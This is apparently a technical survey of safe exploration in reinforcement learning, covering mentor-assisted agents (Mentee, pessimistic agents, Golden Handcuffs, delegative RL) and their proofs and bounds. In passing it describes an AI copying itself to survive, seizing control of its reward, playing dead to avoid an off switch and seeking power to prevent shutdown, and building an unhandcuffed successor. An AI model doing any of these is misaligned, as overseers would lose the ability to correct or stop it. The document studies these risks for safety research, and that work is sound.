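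The lemma assumes that μ contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1. If it did, the agent could have nothing to gain from trying anything new. The assumption still allows very high rewards. For example, an agent that gets 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth has a value of at most 0.94 when γ = 0.9.

### Destruction and incapacitation

The theorem applies to any event E, meaning any property of the agent's whole history. E is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and following a fixed computable policy for k steps from that situation causes E with probability greater than ε, for some fixed k and ε > 0. Otherwise, E becomes inaccessible. For a strongly optimal agent in an environment without heaven, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible.

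By the lemma, if E stays accessible, the agent infinitely often follows the policy that can cause it. Each non-overlapping attempt multiplies the probability that E has not yet happened by at most 1 − ε, so this probability tends to 0.

Now let E be the destruction of the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave the definition open, since any single definition invites objections. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer influence what it observes. It could also mean whatever a particular person, shown the history, would call destruction, because that person's answers could in principle be written as a mathematical function. As an example of an objection, an agent whose rewards have stopped might have already arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine.

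The other possibility is incapacitation, in which destruction becomes inaccessible. Whatever the agent does, no recognisable opportunity remains to bring destruction about with even a small fixed probability. Someone locked in a padded cell is in roughly this position. But an agent can meet the definition without being harmed. For an agent playing an ordinary slot machine, where no pull has lasting effects, destruction is inaccessible from the beginning. The theorem is alarming only in environments where a fatal opportunity keeps recurring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter concede that an event could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that have little to do with true incapacitation.

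The theorem also doesn't show when the agent will come to harm. The agent may soon pull a fatal lever that is within easy reach, but if the harm requires a sequence of actions that the agent rarely completes, it could take far longer to happen than any real machine lasts.

### The weak version

Weak asymptotic optimality allows the agent to ignore opportunities that are too rare to affect its average. If the agent can pull the lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has 20 opportunities in the first million steps. Under geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent may decline all of them, but strong optimality rules this out. The weak version of the theorem therefore concerns situations that make up a positive share of all steps in the long run. With probability 1, E either happens or is no longer accessible from any such situation.

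The earlier argument applies directly to single actions. For longer sequences, the published proof has a gap. It shows that the agent can't always turn back if it is one action away from a possible heaven on a positive share of steps. It then assumes the agent can be in that position only finitely often, which doesn't follow, because a weakly optimal agent may start long sequences very rarely and abandon them. The argument can be repaired for sequences that would be worth starting if they led to heaven. With γ = 0.9 and a current value of 1/2, this covers sequences of up to seven steps, since a heaven that begins on the seventh step is worth at least 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 at the first step.

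Neither version covers agents that are only optimal in mean, and Leike and colleagues proved only that for Thompson sampling. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even if the true environment contains a heaven. For example, Thompson sampling eventually draws the hypothesis that an untried lever leads to heaven.

### Should an agent aim for optimality at all?

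Cohen, Catt and Hutter see the theorem as a reason to stop pursuing asymptotic optimality in dangerous environments. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and he accepts that he could therefore never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to the criterion for a different reason. Like Lattimore and Hutter, they note that an agent in hell counts as successful under it. They regard this as a less obvious way of assuming that every error is recoverable, and point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The two objections reinforce each other, since asymptotic optimality requires the agent to try the fatal action and then doesn't count the result as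 a failure.

In the LessWrong discussion thread *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why we shouldn't return to the Bayes-optimal agent, which stops exploring when it considers the risk too high, if optimality in every environment is too dangerous. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but doesn't necessarily strike the right balance. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, likewise note that AIXI's prior may steer it away from traps or into them. In the thread, Cohen added that the simplest form of his proposal contains a Bayes-optimal agent, with a mentor to help it.

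Another commenter objected that the class of environments is unreasonably large because it includes worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that a person who knows the laws won't change can act well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen answered that we can only be fairly sure they won't change, and that under more realistic uncertainties an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

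A commenter on a different LessWrong post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, made a more precise proposal for restricting the class, which was to assume that, barring catastrophes, there is a limit on how long the agent would ever need to return to the optimal course. This resembles the value-stability condition of Ryabko and Hutter. The commenter thought the assumption approximately true, because most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences. That may well be right, but an agent that tries everything will still find a fatal action, even if only one in a million is fatal. The assumption is useful only if the agent also confines itself to actions that seem reasonable, and then something has to tell it which ones those are.

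Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for his Alignment Newsletter, agreed that an agent needs outside help to avoid every violation of a safety constraint, but he thought some exploration can be safe. A person who tries an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether it will taste good but is quite confident that it isn't poisonous. An agent with a good enough model of its environment could likewise investigate only the uncertainties it is confident are harmless. This seems a fair description of most human exploration, but the theorem is about agents that begin without such a model.

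One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a weaker guarantee, which would compare the agent with the best policy in a class too simple to contain the perfect one. The participant soon realized that a simple class can still contain policies that do well by luck. In the heaven-and-hell example, "always take α" is about as simple as a policy can be, and it is perfect in one of the two environments. Cohen's only suggestion was to compare the agent with a mentor.

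### Mentee

Mentee chooses its own actions when it exploits what it knows, and when it explores, it lets the mentor choose. It has a prior over all computable environments and another over a countable set of policies that the mentor might be following. Both priors must have finite entropy, and the mentor's true policy π_h must be in the set. Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only after the mentor acts.

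At each step, Mentee does one of two things:

- With probability β, it defers to the mentor for that step.
- Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The probability β depends on how much the agent expects to learn by watching the mentor. Let G(m, k) be the information that the agent, k steps ago, expected to gain if the mentor acted for the next m steps. This includes information about the environment and about the mentor's policy. Then

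β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)},

where the sum runs over all m ≥ 1 and all k from 0 to m − 1, leaving out starting times before the agent's first step, and η is a positive constant. The formula closely follows Inq's. Because the weights add up to at most 1, β is roughly η times an average of the expected information per step over runs of different lengths. If the mentor is expected to reveal 0.1 units of information per step over all but the longest runs, then with η = 1 the agent defers on about one step in ten.

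Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the timing of deferral surprisingly delicate. An agent that always defers matches the mentor but never improves on it, and keeps taking up the mentor's time. If the agent defers independently at each step t with probability 1/t, its deferrals eventually stop forming long runs, just as single exploratory steps do, so it may never see the mentor complete ten presses that unlock a reward. Under Mentee's rule, runs of every length remain possible as long as the agent still expects to learn from them.

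### Matching the mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter assume a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides. They prove that, with probability 1, β tends to 0 and, for every ε > 0, the value of Mentee's policy is eventually never more than ε below that of the mentor's policy from the same history.

As with Inq, the first result holds because there is only a finite amount to learn. Let ρₘ be the part of β that comes from an m-step run starting now, and let Ent(w) be the combined entropy of the two priors. The expected sum of ρₘᵐ⁺¹ over all steps is at most

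η · Ent(w) / (m²(m + 1) · w(μ) · w(π_h)).

The published formula leaves out w(π_h), although the derivation requires it. The bound can be large. For m = 1, it is 50,000 if the entropy is 10, η is 1 and both weights are 0.01, so the one-step term could exceed 0.1 on as many as five million steps.

Once the mentor has little left to teach, the agent can predict what would happen if it handed over control, so the mixture ξ gives the mentor's policy nearly the correct value. Merging does the same for the agent's own Bayes-optimal policy π_B. From a late enough history,

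V(π_B, μ) ≥ V(π_B, ξ) − ε ≥ V(π_h, ξ) − ε ≥ V(π_h, μ) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because π_B has the highest value of all policies in ξ. Mentee follows π_B with probability tending to 1, so its value has the same limit guarantee. As in the proof for Inq, the horizon must be bounded because the predictions become accurate only for a fixed number of steps ahead.

The argument doesn't require a good mentor. The agent must reach the mentor's value but can exceed it. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.2, another gives 0.8, and a lever is fatal. A mentor who avoids the lever but picks an arm at random has a value of 0.5. Mentee learns both rewards by watching and then always pulls the better arm, whereas imitation would leave it at 0.5. But if a third arm gives 1 and the mentor never pulls it, Mentee may never find out, and the theorem would still hold.

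The mentor also doesn't need to recognise danger. In other designs, an overseer watches the agent and blocks fatal actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this approach better where the overseer can be trusted to spot such actions, because it interferes less. In a complex environment, however, a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to tell that it is dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen make the same point about their later agent, whose mentors only have to know a safe action.

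### What the mentor does not protect against

But the mentor must be safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that one must be able to trust the mentor not to cause whatever harm one fears from reckless exploration, so the mentor must be a pilot if the agent flies planes, or a surgeon if it performs surgery. Deferrals become rare, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they ever stop. If they continue forever and each carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, one will eventually be fatal.

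The theorem would still hold after such a mistake, because it compares Mentee with a mentor starting from Mentee's own history, and in hell the mentor would do no better. Plaut and colleagues therefore group Mentee's reward guarantee with asymptotic optimality, as guarantees defined relative to an agent's earlier errors. A stronger guarantee would compare Mentee with a mentor who had been in control from the beginning.

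Mentee's exploitation can also be fatal. When it doesn't defer, it takes whatever action has the highest expected reward, even if no mentor has ever taken that action. Suppose it believes a lever leads to heaven with probability 0.6 and to hell with probability 0.4, while the best alternative is worth 1/2. Pulling the lever is worth 0.6, so Mentee pulls it. Experiments that the Bayes-optimal policy makes on its own are equally unprotected. The mentor makes only the additional exploration safe, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter state that the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this by making the agent cautious when it exploits as well.

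### A grid with traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid like the one used to test Inq, but with traps added. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

All the learning agents started out believing that each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Mentee's possible mentors were all the policies that, in each cell, choose at random from some non-empty set of the four directions. There are 15 such sets per cell and so 15¹⁰⁰ policies, but the agent could update its beliefs for each cell separately. Planning worked as in the tests of Inq, but with 1,200 simulated futures per decision instead of 600. Mentee's η was 0.1.

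Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. This is unsurprising on this grid, because an agent that enters ten unknown cells, each with a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, has only about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding every trap. Mentee lost some reward because its probability of deferring fell slowly, and because its approximate planner was slow to bring it back to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

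The results were similar across several random seeds and show that a weak but safe mentor can be enough. They don't show how much of the advantage came from the mentor, because the comparison did not include a Bayes-optimal agent without one. Such an agent might also have avoided many traps, since it has no separate incentive to explore and a penalty of −30 forever would make most unknown cells unattractive. The mentor also knew the location of every trap, which was the most important knowledge in this experiment. A human mentor in an unfamiliar environment would often lack such knowledge.

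## Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, but when acting on its own it would still choose a lever that leads to heaven with probability 0.6 and to hell with probability 0.4 over a guaranteed reward of 1/2. The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 can refuse the lever because it judges a plan by the worst result it still considers reasonably likely. They adapted the idea from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which judges a plan by its best result.

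### The worst case among the likely hypotheses

The designer chooses a level of pessimism β between 0 and 1, for example 0.95. At each step, the agent collects environments from its class in order of decreasing posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds β. The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest value across the collected environments. The agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

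With β = 0.95, the agent at the lever has to collect both environments, because the more probable one has a weight of only 0.6. Pulling the lever is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent takes the alternative. With β = 0.5, it would collect only the environment in which the lever leads to heaven, and it would pull the lever.

A pessimist seldom has a reason to try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better behaviour. At each step, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and also draws a policy from its beliefs about the mentor. Let X be the value of the drawn policy in the drawn environment, Y the highest pessimistic value of any policy, and Z a fresh random number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the action if

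X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks the mentor with probability 0.15. If the mentor seems to offer no improvement, the agent acts on its own. The condition Y = 0 covers situations where every policy might turn out as badly as possible. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive number, so that this condition holds only finitely often. The agent itself always considers a reward of 0 possible.

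### As good as the mentor in the limit

Suppose the true environment and the mentor's policy both belong to the classes the agent considers, and the agent discounts geometrically. With probability 1, for every ε > 0, there is a time after which the value of the pessimistic policy is at most ε below the value of the mentor's policy from the same history. The probability of asking the mentor tends to 0.

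The worst case over the collected environments improves with experience because their predictions along the agent's path converge. Each environment either loses all its posterior weight or comes to make nearly the same predictions as the true one. Cohen and Hutter show that the limits of the posterior weights add up to 1, so no fixed share of the weight can keep moving to new environments. From some time on, the agent therefore collects only environments whose predictions are nearly correct, and even in the worst of them the agent's own policy has nearly its true value.

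The comparison with the mentor is proved by contradiction. If the mentor's policy stayed better by a fixed amount, the agent would keep asking the mentor with at least some fixed probability, so runs of k consecutive mentor steps would recur for every k. The collected environments that survived would predict these runs correctly, and the agent would match any advantage that appears within k steps. Any remaining advantage would have to lie more than k steps ahead. But with γ = 0.9, everything beyond the next 44 steps is worth less than 0.01, and a larger k makes this remainder arbitrarily small, which contradicts the fixed advantage.

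The agent can also do better than its mentor. In an example from the same paper, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor decides by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1. For richer environments, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. An agent with β = 0.99 should exploit any regularity that its evidence makes more than 99 per cent certain. They hesitantly guess that people miss such regularities very often.

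### Events without precedent

The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event E is a set of histories that each end with the agent's latest action, such as all histories in which the agent has just pulled the lever. The agent's class need only be rich enough to contain environments in which E has consequences, and the designer doesn't have to know how to describe E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can simulate within given limits of time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can check within somewhat tighter limits.

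Let μ_E be the environment that behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. Until E happens, both assign the same probabilities to what the agent observes, so the weight of μ_E stays at a constant fraction c of the weight of μ. If β is high enough, the agent always includes μ_E in the set of environments over which it takes the worst case, so every plan that starts by causing E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a positive value, and if there is none, the mentor decides.

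Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of imaginary hell to keep the agent on an arbitrary policy. Here, the imagined hell follows any unprecedented event E. Once the mentor has caused E and rewards continue, the evidence rules out μ_E, the environment in which E leads to hell.

The agent could still drop μ_E if bad luck made μ itself look improbable. By Doob's inequality, which also protects the optimistic agent from deleting the true environment, the probability that the weight of μ ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k. It follows that, with probability at least

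1 − (1 − β)/(c · w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Only the mentor can do so.

This requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰ and the check for E takes 10 extra bits, so that c is 2⁻¹⁰, then keeping the failure probability to at most 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be about 9 × 10⁻¹². Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first act alone for a long time, and the agent could start with the resulting posterior as its prior. If μ has a weight of 1/2 by then, 1 − β can be about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the same limit on failure.

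For example, E can be the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. If a program can check this within the limits, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action tends to 0 as β tends to 1.

Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism will discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose the agent thinks its reward may be whatever number is typed on a certain keyboard, or may reflect how satisfied the operators are. A Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which explanation is right. A pessimist that considers both explanations would expect little from this, because the operators would presumably be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation, not as a result, and add that a pessimist should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

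### A reward that never comes

Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, published in April 2026, has explicit bounds. It also uses an ordinary Bayesian expectation instead of the worst case. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments in which the reward can be −L, where the designer chooses L, for example 100. The agent never observes a negative reward, yet it can't rule out that something new would bring one.

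Golden handcuffs are benefits that make it too costly for an employee to leave, and the agent likewise becomes more cautious the better it is doing. Suppose that it receives 0.5 at every step and considers a new scheme that leads to −L forever with probability p and to 1 forever otherwise. The scheme is worth

1 − (L + 1)p,

so for L = 100, the agent rejects it if p is above 0.5 per cent. If the agent already receives 0.9 at every step, 0.1 per cent is enough.

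Caution does not help if every action looks bad, so the agent can also hand control to one of several mentors. At step t it proceeds as follows:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a scheduled run, that mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent draws a mentor at random and lets it act for a run of ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If no run begins, the agent computes V⋆(ξ, h), the highest value that any policy has under its mixture ξ. If this is −1 or less, a mentor acts.
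4. If it is above −1, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

For γ = 0.9, a scheduled run begins with probability 0.1 at step 1,000 and lasts about 12 steps. At step 1,000,000, a run begins with probability 0.01 and lasts 23 steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen call the condition in the third step the safety trigger. No policy's true value can be as low as −1, so the trigger fires only when the mixture assigns substantial probability to negative rewards.

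### How often the safety trigger can fire

Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps at which the trigger condition holds is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

To see why, compare the mixture with a copy of it that rules out negative rewards. Whenever the mixture gives some probability to a negative next reward and the reward isn't negative, the copy gave a higher probability to what happened. But this advantage can't grow indefinitely, because ξ(h) is always at least w(μ) · μ(h). The probabilities that the mixture gives to an immediate negative reward therefore add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)) in expectation. With a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, this bound is about 13.9. If each of these probabilities were either 0 or 0.02, for example, the mixture could give 0.02 on at most about 690 steps on average.

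The agent also looks further ahead. For negative rewards i steps in the future, the sum of the probabilities is at most i times as large, because one can divide the agent's life into i interleaved series of steps and apply the argument to each. Weighting these sums by the discount and adding them up gives a total of at most ln(1/w(μ))/(1 − γ).

Since no reward is worse than −L, the predicted value can reach −1 only if the discounted probability of negative rewards is at least 1/L. The number of triggers is therefore at most L times the sum of these probabilities. With L = 100, γ = 0.9 and w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 13,900 expected triggers, or 1.4 per cent of the first million steps.

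The scheduled runs can take far more of the mentors' time. Their expected lengths add up to as much as about 31 per cent of the first million steps and 5 per cent of the first billion. The true shares are lower because these sums include runs that would overlap. In the long run, the share of steps taken up by the triggers and the runs tends to zero, and the agent makes all other decisions itself.

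### Competing with the best mentor

The capability theorem compares the agent with every mentor that it picks with at least some probability q when a scheduled run begins. At step t, let Dₜ be the amount by which the best of these mentors would exceed the agent's value from the current history, or 0 if none would. If all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected sum of Dₜ² over the first T steps is at most

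T^(2/3) · [ ln T/(4(1 − γ)) + 6(L + 1)² + 4(L + 2)²/q² · ln(1/w(μ)) ],

plus terms that grow more slowly with T. Since T^(2/3) · ln T grows more slowly than T, the average squared gap tends to 0.

The proof follows a chain of comparisons. Let π_h be a mentor's policy and π_G the agent's own, and let ≲ mean "at most, apart from an error". From the current history,

V(π_h, μ) ≲ V(π_h, ξ) ≤ V⋆(ξ) ≲ V(π_G, ξ) ≲ V(π_G, μ).

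The last error is small because the forecasts of ξ and μ merge along the agent's path. The expected sum of the squared differences between their forecasts for the agent's own policy is at most ln(1/w(μ)). The middle error arises because scheduled runs and safety triggers sometimes interrupt the Bayes-optimal policy, but both become rare.

The first error concerns what would happen if the mentor took over. The agent begins a run with this mentor with probability at least q · t^(−1/3). If ξ and μ differ by D on such a run, they differ by at least q · t^(−1/3) · D under the agent's own policy, and merging limits how often that can happen. But values under ξ range from −L to 1, so a difference of D can change a value by as much as (L + 1)D. Squaring this produces the factor of roughly L² in the bound.

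Committing to whole runs matters. At step one million, the agent begins a run of 23 steps with probability 0.01. If it instead decided at each step whether to defer, with the same probability, the mentor would get 23 consecutive steps with probability 10⁻⁴⁶, and the mixture could be wrong about the mentor for an extremely long time. The runs also have to get longer, because the agent doesn't test forecasts beyond the end of a run. With this schedule, the steps after a run carry at most a share t^(−1/6) of the discount weight.

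The exponent 1/3 balances the time spent on runs against the errors about the mentors. If runs began with probability t^(−a), they would take up about T^(1−a) of the first T steps, and the errors would grow as T^(2a). These rates are equal when a is 1/3.

This guarantee, like Mentee's, compares the agent with a mentor that takes over from the agent's own history, so past losses don't count. If the optimising policy enters a hell at step 10, the gap between agent and mentor is 0 at every later step. The safety trigger therefore has to protect against irreversible mistakes.

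### When a program would stop

The trigger fires in situations that are new in a sense Ebtekar and Cohen define using stopping complexity, the amount of information needed to specify when to stop reading an infinite sequence. Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced the underlying idea in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016).

A program can read a sequence one symbol at a time, without looking ahead. The stopping complexity of a finite sequence x is the length in bits of the shortest such program that stops after reading exactly x. For example, a program that prints the results of a million coin flips typically needs about a million bits, because it has to contain the results. A program that reads the flips and stops after the millionth only has to contain the number one million, which has a short description. Stopping after flip 583,291 usually takes at least 20 bits for the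 number. But if this flip happens to complete the first run of 20 heads, a shorter program might stop at the end of that run, without containing the flip's number.

For an agent, the sequence is its history. The first pull of a lever has low stopping complexity, since "stop when the agent pulls the lever" is a short program. The stopping complexity is higher for an uneventful button press at step 583,291, because only the step number distinguishes it from the presses before and after it.

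*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) shows that several definitions of this quantity agree. One uses the simplest machine that stops after reading x. Another uses the simplest procedure for listing a set that contains x and in which no sequence is the beginning of another. Such a set marks at most one stopping point in any infinite sequence, just as a machine does. The paper uses plain complexity, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen use programs that mark their own end, so the probabilities of random programs add up to at most 1.

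The stopping probability S(x) is the probability that such a program, if made of random bits, stops after reading exactly x. A program of K bits contributes 2^(−K) to S(x), so a low stopping complexity implies a high stopping probability. Along any single history, these probabilities add up to at most 1, because a program can stop only once. At most 100 moments in a history can therefore have a stopping probability of 1 per cent or more, however long the history is.

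### Why the agent avoids simple new events

By the safety theorem, the trigger condition holds whenever S(h) is at least C/(L + 1), where the constant C depends only on the universal machine used to define the prior.

To prove it, take any program that describes an environment and fits the history h, and any second program that stops after reading exactly h. Combine them into an environment that behaves like the first until the second one stops and then gives a reward of −L forever. The combination fits the history equally well, since the two environments differ only from now on. Telling the machine to combine two programs takes some fixed number of bits b. The mixture must therefore give a probability of at least 2^(−b) · S(h) to a reward of −L from now on, and

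V⋆(ξ, h) ≤ 1 − (L + 1) · 2^(−b) · S(h).

The right-hand side is −1 or less when S(h) is at least 2^(b+1)/(L + 1), so C can be 2^(b+1).

The same calculation applies after an action. When the optimising policy is in control, at least one action has a value above −1, and the policy takes the one with the highest value. It therefore never takes an action after which the stopping probability would reach the threshold.

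This leads to a guarantee about events. Let K be the length of the shortest program that decides whether an event E has just happened. A program that stops the first time E happens is longer by only a constant. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C′),

where C′ is another constant that does not depend on E or L, the optimising policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, nobody has to identify E in advance. If the designer trusts the mentors never to complete a particular catastrophic sequence of actions, and a program of K bits can recognise that sequence, the agent will never complete it either.

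Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this one has no probability of failure. It also doesn't require the true environment to be in the agent's class, since the proof uses only the mixture and the history. The capability theorem and the bound on triggers do need this assumption.

The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. The optimising policy can cause E for the nth time only if

n · log²(n + 1) > L/2^(K + C′),

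with logarithms to base 2. If L is 1,024 times the minimum for excluding E, all of the first 37 occurrences must come from mentors. After that, the corollary no longer forbids E. A more specific event, such as pulling the lever while somebody is standing next to it, may still be new, but it usually takes a longer program to recognise.

A catastrophe might also begin without any action by the optimising policy, for example when the agent observes that it has gained control over its reward. If a short program can recognise this moment, the trigger fires at once, and a mentor can take precautions or shut the agent down. If the mentors are short programs, E can be the event that the agent takes an action no mentor would ever take. A large enough L then rules out all such actions.

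### What a large penalty costs

Excluding an event of K bits requires a penalty L of order 2^K, but a larger L weakens the other guarantee, because the bound on the squared gaps grows with L². Each squared gap is at most 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below T, which requires T to be at least of order L⁶.

The table uses γ = 0.9, w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰ and a single mentor, so that q is 1. It ignores the unknown constant C′.

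| Penalty L | Longest excluded event | Bound on expected triggers | Steps before the capability bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 bits | 13,900 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2²⁰ | 20 bits | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 2⁵⁰ | 50 bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁹⁵ |

The agent with the modest figure of 13,900 triggers thus has hardly any proven protection. With L = 100, the corollary covers only events for which K + C′ is at most 6.6 bits, and C′ alone may well be larger. Even 50 bits is only six characters of text, and a program that recognises a real catastrophe from an agent's observations would surely be far longer. At 1,000 bits, the capability bound remains trivial for about 10¹⁸¹¹ steps. More mentors weaken the bound further. With ten equally likely mentors, q is 0.1, and the figure for L = 100 rises from 2.6 × 10¹⁷ to about 2 × 10²³.

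These numbers come from the bound rather than from measurements. A real agent might do much better, because the proof allows for the largest error that a penalty of L could cause at every step. Frequent triggers don't necessarily make an agent worse than its mentor either, since an agent that defers to its only mentor at every step performs exactly as well as the mentor.

Some of the delay, however, is real. One can apply the corollary to the trivial event that the agent takes an action of any kind, which happens for the nth time at step n. Suppose that a program of 10 bits can recognise this event and that L is just large enough to exclude events of 50 bits. The constant C′ cancels out, and the optimising policy can't act until

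n · log²(n + 1) > 2⁴⁰,

which takes about 1.2 billion steps. Until then, the mentors make every decision. An agent that treats every simple novelty as a possible disaster has to treat its own first steps that way too, since early step numbers are also easy to describe.

Cohen and Hutter's agent faces a similar trade-off. If describing E takes K extra bits, the fraction c is about 2^(−K), so 1 − β must shrink at the same exponential rate. Their performance theorem holds for every fixed β below 1, but it gives no rate that would quantify the trade-off.

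### Limits that remain with unlimited data

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no program can run their agent exactly. It would have to compute the universal mixture and decide whether the best value is −1 or less, and this trigger is undecidable. Restricting the class to environments with limited computing time, as Cohen and Hutter do, would help against events that a program can check quickly, but the algorithm would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate the ideal predictor well enough to make a practical version possible. They add that experiments are needed to find out whether safety and performance can be balanced on real tasks.

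The agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones. A penalty large enough to exclude new events of a given complexity also excludes any that would mean the agent had done better than any mentor could. The agent can therefore improve on its mentors only in ways that a short program wouldn't detect as new. In the coin example, the agent may choose heads more often than its mentor, since heads has many precedents. But it might be unable to find a cure that no mentor could have discovered, or to be the first to use a powerful new tool. More adventurous mentors would set more precedents, but Ebtekar and Cohen recommend them only if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

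Mentors also have to be safe in situations that the optimising policy and other mentors have created. A pilot who never causes a stall in his own flying may still crash if he takes over in the middle of a steep climb. The corollary guarantees that the optimising policy won't cause E first, but not that a mentor can always avoid E from an unfamiliar position. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore list the feasibility of safe mentors as a question for further study.

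The optimising policy also plans as if no mentor would ever take over, even though one might. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an older proposal for agents with an off switch, in which the agent plans as if the switch did nothing. Such an agent has no direct reason to protect or disable the switch. But if it learns that its operators expect the switch to work and would scrap the machine otherwise, it may play dead when they press it. Since playing dead could reduce its reward, it may also try to persuade people or gain power so that it never has to. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust, because its trigger depends on its own predictions and lets a mentor step in when something unexpected goes wrong.

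That protection fails if the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs. The trigger may still fire in the original agent, but the mentor would then control only that agent and might be unable to stop the successor. The corollary rules out building a successor only if L is large enough for a program that recognises the act and no mentor has yet built one. Ebtekar and Cohen leave preventing unsafe successors to future work.

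## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The performance guarantees for Mentee, the pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent leave out what the agent has lost through earlier mistakes, which regret includes. With a mentor's help, an agent can keep its regret sublinear even in the heaven-and-hell example, where no agent can do so alone. But the known proofs of sublinear regret restrict the environment more than the guarantees for those three agents do.

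### Delegating whatever might be fatal

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for a class of N Markov decision processes that may contain traps. The processes share a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and a known reward function. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to a mentor. If it delegates, it sees which action the mentor takes and which state follows.

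An action counts as safe in a given state if it doesn't lower the best attainable value in the limit as γ tends to 1. In that limit a detour of a few steps costs nothing, while a trap still costs a fixed amount. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It takes only safe actions.
- With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and the mentor's policy in it, and the mentor must meet the conditions under every hypothesis. This lets delegation avoid the heaven-and-hell problem. A mentor who takes only safe actions must take α in the environment where α leads to heaven, and β in the other. If the agent delegates the first step, it learns from the mentor's choice which environment it is in, without entering hell.

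The agent starts with equal weights on all hypotheses and works in periods of T steps:

1. At the start of a period, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling.
2. At each step, it considers the action that is optimal under this hypothesis. If the mentor might take that action according to every remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its posterior and discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

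If the agent discards the hypothesis it has drawn, for the rest of the period it takes any action it knows to be safe, and delegates when it knows of none.

Without the third step, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could keep forcing the agent to delegate. But this step may also make the agent discard the true hypothesis. The probability of this is at most about η(N − 1), or 0.9 per cent for 10 hypotheses and η = 0.001.

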